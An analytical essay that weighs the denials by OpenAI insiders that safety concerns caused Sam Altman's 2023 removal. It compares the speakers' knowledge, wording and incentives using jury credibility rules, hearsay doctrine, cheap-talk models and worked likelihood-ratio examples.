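He learned a little more over the weekend. Two directors called him on Saturday about coming back, and negotiations went on for days. Murati texted him that the directors had given her their reasons, but she didn't list them in the published exchange. In his replies, Altman seemed worried about what those reasons might be. According to The Verge, he offered to "just walk away if that helps," and said he wasn't sure what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me."

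Altman's claim in *Reflections* that nobody could get satisfactory answers is fair as a description of those few days. It is less satisfactory as his account in January 2025, after the review had ended, Toner had given her podcast interview, and he had rejoined a board on which D'Angelo still sat. thezvi wrote that Altman had a much better idea of what happened than he was admitting. That is probably right, although *Reflections* described what people knew at the time and didn't cover what he had found out since.

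Altman has served on the board with D'Angelo since March 2024. If D'Angelo voted to fire Altman out of worry about AGI, Altman is one of the few people he might have told, so Altman's remark in the Bloomberg interview could be based on more than Toner's outburst. However, Altman didn't claim any such source.

Altman is far better placed to describe his own actions than the directors' thinking. He knows whether he spoke to Jason Kwon before telling Murati that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, and how he came to believe that the safety board had approved three enhancements. His answers would show whether the directors' complaints were well founded. But his most specific public remarks about his removal are about what the directors were thinking, which each of them knows better than he does.

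### What each explanation would have cost him

Both explanations were bad for Altman, but they were not equally bad all the time.

In November 2023, Altman had more to lose from an accusation of dishonesty than from a disagreement over how fast OpenAI should move. The board had publicly accused him of dishonesty, and he could have lost his job again if WilmerHale had found that he lied. His investors, by contrast, wanted products, and nearly all his employees had just threatened to quit in support of him. A disagreement over speed would have hurt OpenAI more than it hurt him, because the company had to persuade customers and governments that its models were safe.

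By the summer of 2024, the two explanations for Altman's firing, dishonesty and a disagreement over safety, carried more similar risks for him. The review had found that his conduct did not mandate removal, so the charge of dishonesty was less of a threat to his job. But Jan Leike had left, complaining that safety came second to products, and if Altman had said his directors fired him for moving too fast, he would have been agreeing with Leike.

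A flat denial that safety was involved would also have been awkward for Altman. Toner had just said publicly that he misinformed the board about safety processes, and reporters would have asked him about each case. He also didn't need to deny it, because Lightcap and Shear already had, as had OpenAI in its summary of the review. A denial from Altman would have convinced few people while his candor was in question. The lack of one is therefore only slight evidence that he couldn't have made it truthfully.

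The phrase "governance failure" was useful in January 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure, which it did that October. If a badly designed organization was to blame for Altman's removal, that was an argument for redesigning it. In the Bloomberg interview, Altman said that some things about the original conception "didn't work at all," and named the structure as one of them. The phrase also let him avoid choosing between the two explanations.

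Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that "nobody has more to lose than Altman" at the trial. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and unwind the restructuring. The company was worth $852 billion and was planning to go public. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public that year, citing concerns about AI safety, according to Fortune.

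Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central fight as being over whether either man could "be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control." If Altman had testified that the directors fired him over safety, Musk could have pointed to a board of insiders who thought OpenAI had abandoned its mission. If Altman had said they fired him for lying, he would have damaged his credibility on every other point, including what he had promised Musk in OpenAI's early years. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, she said part of it was about whether the jury would find the witnesses credible. Dishonesty was therefore probably the more damaging admission, as it had been in 2023.

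Altman admitted no wrongdoing by referring to "misunderstandings." He might have chosen the word because his directors really had misunderstood him, but a careful lawyer would also have recommended it if he were guilty.

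## How the denials compare by knowledge, wording and incentive

Altman never clearly confirmed or denied that safety was the reason for his removal. The table below compares his accounts with those of the other insiders. It omits Adam D'Angelo because he doesn't appear to have explained his vote publicly.

| Speaker and date | What the speaker ruled out | How the speaker knew | Main incentive | Under oath? |
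|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap, 18 November 2023 | Anything wrong with OpenAI's safety practices | Talks with the directors after the vote | Keep staff and customers from leaving | No |
| Emmett Shear, 20 November 2023 and a later interview | A "specific disagreement on safety"; later, any significant difference of belief about AI's timing or dangers | Talks with the directors after the vote | Calm employees who feared a slowdown | No |
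| Helen Toner, from 29 November 2023 | A wish to slow OpenAI down | Her own vote, and weeks of discussion with the other three | Answer the charge of an ideological takeover | No |
| OpenAI, summarizing the WilmerHale review, 8 March 2024 | Concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development | Interviews, including with former directors, and documents | Reassure investors and customers | No |
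| Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, May 2024 | That any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman | WilmerHale's briefings | Defend the chief executive they had kept | No |
| Mira Murati, 2025 | Nothing about the directors' reasons; she called her own criticism "completely management related" | Her own dealings with Altman | Justify helping him return, but also promote a rival company | Yes |
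| Ilya Sutskever, 2025 and 2026 | Nothing, in the published testimony | His own vote, and what Murati told him | Protect a stake worth billions, but also promote a rival company | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley, 2025 | Nothing; she agreed that false statements about safety reviews were a factor | Her own vote | Vindicate that vote | Yes |
| Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026 | An intention to deceive the board | His own conduct, and guesses about the directors | Keep his job and his credibility | At the trial |

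Shear, Toner and OpenAI's summary all deny a dispute over the pace of development, and Shear's clearest denial came in his later interview. Lightcap and the summary deny that OpenAI's products or practices were at fault. Nobody has explicitly denied that Altman's honesty about safety processes played a part.

Lightcap's phrase "anything related to" safety practices would rule out a safety concern as even a contributing cause if he meant the words literally, and so would the Wall Street Journal's paraphrase of Toner in December 2023. Taylor and Summers denied that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, but they did not deny that one had contributed. Altman denied only that he had been trying to deceive the board.

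Lightcap and Shear could hardly have denied Toner's specific accusation, because she didn't make it publicly until May 2024. Taylor and Summers could have denied it, but they didn't address it.

The speakers who knew least tended to make the broadest denials. This was true of Lightcap, Taylor and Summers, who had no vote on the removal. Toner, who did vote, denied in her own words only a wish to slow the company down. McCauley also voted and denied nothing. This pattern would be expected if false statements about safety reviews contributed to the firing, because people who knew that would avoid a denial broad enough to be untrue. But it could also have arisen because people trying to reassure others choose sweeping words.

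Nobody made any of the outright denials under oath. The closest to a sworn denial is Murati's remark, which describes her own complaints. There are innocent explanations for this. The judge kept WilmerHale's conclusions from the jury, and the lawyers may never have asked the directors about a dispute over speed. Still, the public has not seen a lawyer cross-examine any of these people about their denials.

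### What judges tell jurors

Federal courts have standard advice for jurors on whom to believe. The version for civil trials in the western states, the Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, lists seven things that jurors may consider, and adds an eighth for anything else that bears on believability:

- how well the witness could see, hear or know the things they describe
- the witness's memory
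- the witness's manner while testifying
- any interest in the outcome of the case
- any bias or prejudice
- whether other evidence contradicts the testimony
- how reasonable the testimony is in light of all the evidence

The current text dates from August 2026, so the jurors in *Musk v. Altman* may have heard slightly different words in May.

Lightcap and Shear wrote within days of the removal, but they knew about it only from what others had told them. McCauley knew her own reasons but described them about two years later, when she may have remembered them less accurately. Sutskever's memo to the directors is a firsthand record of his own complaints, and it depends less on memory because he wrote it before the vote.

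A speaker's manner is much less help in judging these statements, and it can't be observed in a memo or a post. A reporter for The Mendocino Voice (2026) thought McCauley seemed nervous and at times halting in her video, but honest people are often nervous when lawyers question them on camera.

The instruction lists interest and bias separately, and Toner's case shows why. She owned no shares in OpenAI and so had no financial interest in the company, but Altman had tried to push her off the board, which gave her a possible reason for bias. Musk's lawyers concentrated on interest. According to The American Bazaar (2026), they got Achiam, a witness, to confirm that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million.

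The instruction also says that the weight of the evidence doesn't necessarily depend on the number of witnesses. Jurors may believe only part of what a witness says, and they shouldn't decide that testimony is untrue just because it differs from someone else's. For example, Toner and Murati disagree about whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. A juror could think Toner is wrong about that and still believe her account of why she voted as she did.

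An honest witness with a good memory can still mislead people by choosing the wrong words. The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), list perception, memory and narration (how the witness words the account) as the factors to weigh in any testimony. Narration is the main problem with these denials, because "safety" can refer to a product, a schedule or a review.

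### Statements that hurt the speaker

Courts have long given more weight to statements that harm the person making them. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow some hearsay from people who can't testify if the statement was so contrary to the speaker's financial interest, or so likely to expose them to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The drafters assumed that people don't say damaging things about themselves without good reason to think them true.

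The rule hardly applies to these speakers, who are alive and mostly able to testify, but its reasoning does. Lightcap had nothing to lose by his denial. If he had instead told staff that the directors were upset about a safety review, he would have alarmed customers and put his colleagues' stock sale at greater risk, so people would have had good reason to believe him.

Toner's incentive is harder to judge because she mainly had her reputation to lose. The drafters of the hearsay exception for statements against interest wanted it to cover statements that would expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace," and thought people could fear these as much as losing money. Congress removed those words after a House committee decided that such statements weren't reliable enough. A reader outside a courtroom can still side with the drafters, but Toner risked disgrace whatever she said, either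 with her critics or with people who feared AI.

Whether a statement hurts the speaker also depends on who is listening. In the drafters' example, a man in custody admits his own guilt and implicates someone else, perhaps to please the authorities. If he said the same thing to an acquaintance, it might well count as against his interest. Shear's criticism of the board that had just hired him probably helped him, even though it seems to go against his interest, because the employees he needed to win over were furious with that board.

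In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to apply the test for statements against interest to each remark separately, so one damaging admission doesn't make the remarks around it believable. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review should be read the same way. It was awkward for the company to announce that the old board's post about Altman's candor had been accurate, and for Taylor to tell reporters that the review "concluded the board acted in good faith," as OODA Loop (2024) quotes him. That awkwardness makes both statements somewhat more credible. But the finding that product safety played no part was good for business, and publishing it alongside a less welcome finding doesn't make it more credible.

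Murati's "completely management related" does fairly well on this test, because she was running a competitor when she said it.

### When talk is cheap

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for situations in which a better-informed speaker wants something different from the listener and faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much the listener can learn in this situation. The speaker knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the listener, allowing for the speaker's motives, then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior, the speaker reveals only which range the fact falls in. Under the model's assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

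Suppose, for example, that a product fault has a seriousness between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only an executive knows it. Customers take precautions equal to their best estimate of the seriousness. The executive always wants their precautions to be 10 points below the true seriousness, and he dislikes overshooting and undershooting that target equally. The customers know all this.

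If customers believed his exact numbers, he would subtract 10 every time, so they can't believe them. But he can credibly say "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above it. Customers who hear "minor" take precautions of 35, the middle of that range, and customers who hear "serious" take precautions of 85. When the true figure is exactly 70, he wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He prefers "minor" below 70 and "serious" above it, so he has no reason to lie. If the gap between what he wants and what the facts justify were 25 points or more, no dividing line would remove his reason to lie, and customers would learn nothing from him.

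The sender can reveal everything if the two sides want exactly the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the sender's message conveys no useful information, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject.

Lightcap's memo falls between those extremes. He wanted employees and customers to stay, and they wanted to know whether they had anything to worry about. If ChatGPT had been dangerous, he would have had his own reasons to warn them, since hiding it could have ruined the company later. So his memo is informative about whether there was a disaster, but much less so about whether Altman had misreported a review. "Minor" in the example covers everything from 0 to 70, and Lightcap's list of excluded causes may cover a similarly wide range of facts.

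A false denial in November 2023 carried some risk, because any of the four directors could have exposed it. Lying under oath is riskier still. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A deposition is closer to the second case, because perjury is a crime but witnesses don't have to volunteer what the lawyers don't ask. This makes McCauley's sworn "yes" more believable than a post on X, but Sutskever's silence about safety in his published testimony isn't a sworn denial.

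### Putting numbers on a denial

A denial's weight as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would issue the denial if it were true, divided by the probability that they would issue it if it were false. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the removal had a safety cause. Suppose also that an executive facing a staff revolt has a 0.9 chance of denying a safety cause if there was none, and a 0.8 chance if there was one. Across 200 such companies, 100 with a safety cause and 100 without, executives would issue 80 false denials and 90 true ones. Since 80 of the 170 denials are false, hearing one lowers the probability of a safety cause only from 50 to 47 percent. The effect is small because the likelihood ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.8, is about 1.1, which is close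 to 1.

Now suppose that another speaker is twice as likely to deny a safety cause when the denial is true (a probability of 0.8) as when it is false (0.4). In the same 200 companies, such speakers issue 80 true denials and 40 false ones, so the probability of a safety cause after a denial falls to 33 percent. Lightcap's memo is probably closer to the earlier example, in which a denial left the probability at 47 percent. Toner's denial of a wish to slow OpenAI down is probably at least as strong as the denials in this second example, but only as evidence about pace.

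That limit matters because "a safety cause" can mean several things. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the main reason was a dispute over pace, 20 percent that it was false statements about safety reviews, and 40 percent that it was something unrelated to safety. A director then denies that there was a dispute over pace. Suppose she is half as likely to make that denial if such a dispute was the main reason as she is under either of the other explanations.

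The weight on pace drops from 40 to 20, and the other two stay at 20 and 40. Dividing each by the new total of 80 gives probabilities of 25 percent for pace, 25 percent for false statements about safety reviews, and 50 percent for something unrelated. The denial lowers the probability of some safety cause from 60 percent to 50, but it raises the probability of false statements from 20 percent to 25, because the director cast doubt on a rival explanation. The real reasons could have overlapped, which would complicate the arithmetic, but someone who treats a denial about pace as a denial about honesty may be moving the estimate for false statements in the wrong direction.

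### Who was repeating whom

Several denials would be stronger evidence than one if each speaker had learned the facts separately. If each denial were twice as likely to be made if true as if false, three independent denials would together be 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, times as likely. Starting from even odds, they would lower the probability of a safety cause to one in nine, or about 11 percent.

If all three speakers are repeating what the same directors told them, the probability stays at 33 percent, because they would repeat the directors' answer whether it was true or false. Real speakers may know a little more than they were told. If each added some knowledge of their own with a ratio of 1.1, on top of the directors' 2, the combined ratio would be about 2.7 and the probability 27 percent.

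Lightcap and Shear both got their information from the directors after the vote. Neither seems to have had much to check it against, and Shear was soon demanding evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from that week. Taylor and Summers relied on WilmerHale, which relied partly on interviews with the former directors. Taylor repeated the firm's conclusions to reporters on a video call and described the matter as "simply a breakdown in trust," so his statement does not add an independent source.

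WilmerHale's lawyers also read documents, which gave them evidence that Lightcap and Shear lacked. Later criticism of the directors can't have influenced anything they wrote before voting to fire Altman, so the review does more than repeat the earlier denials.

Lightcap may also have been relying on Altman's account. Lightcap's explanation, a breakdown in communication, sounds more like Altman's later talk of misunderstandings than like anything the directors wrote. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." But there is no evidence that Lightcap got such a call, and he may have softened what the directors told him.

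Lightcap and Shear spoke to the directors on different days, so it is unlikely that both badly misheard them. But their denials could still be misleading if the directors gave both men the same incomplete answer.

The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo has the same weakness, since Sutskever and McCauley both relied on Murati for what Altman had told her.

The many employees who never contradicted the denials did not necessarily agree with them. OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing employees' vested equity at risk, which gave them a reason to keep quiet whichever account of the removal is right. Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity so that the agreement wouldn't bind him. Altman said in May 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it.

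### The directors' steady account

Everyone in the table had a motive, so rejecting every statement with a motive behind it would leave none. Self-serving explanations also often change when people's circumstances do, but the directors' explanation hardly changed when theirs did.

In November 2023 the directors wrote that Altman hadn't been candid and had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That December, before Musk filed the lawsuit, people familiar with the board's thinking told Bloomberg that the directors had spent months considering his "strategic maneuvering" and lack of transparency with them. Toner's testimony, recorded in 2025, again focused on honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noticed in court that some of it repeated her 2024 podcast and that it resembled Murati's testimony.

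Lawyers with opposite aims had also questioned these witnesses about the same events. Musk's side used their testimony to attack Altman. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI also played recordings of McCauley and Murati, to show that the company's leaders thought it needed enormous outside investment. OpenAI evidently wanted the jury to believe McCauley on that point.

Under the rules of evidence, if one side suggests that a witness recently made up a story or acquired a motive to lie, the other side can show that the witness told the same story earlier. The 2023 statements are good evidence against the idea that the directors invented their explanation for Musk's case. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that the directors wanted to protect themselves from the start, since investors were threatening legal action within days of the removal. But the board gave its explanation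 about candor on 17 November, before the staff revolt and the charge of a takeover.

This argument makes it very likely that the directors really had stopped trusting Altman. Discounting a denial doesn't make it false. A denial with a likelihood ratio close to 1 barely changes what a reader believes, but the ratio should be higher if the speaker repeats the denial after the original motive has weakened. Toner did this in 2025, when she again rejected the story of "safety versus progress".

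Toner has said for years that she wasn't trying to slow OpenAI down. That consistency makes her denial more credible, but the denial is narrow and leaves open what Altman had been untruthful about. The broader claim, that safety wasn't the reason at all, hasn't been consistent. It rests on one reporter's paraphrase and fits poorly with what Toner and McCauley said later.

Questioning by opposing lawyers doesn't necessarily make an account broader, because each side asks about whatever helps its client. Musk's lawyers wanted examples of lying, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted examples of haste and inexperience. A director could answer all their questions truthfully without explaining how much it had mattered to her that some of the lies were about safety.
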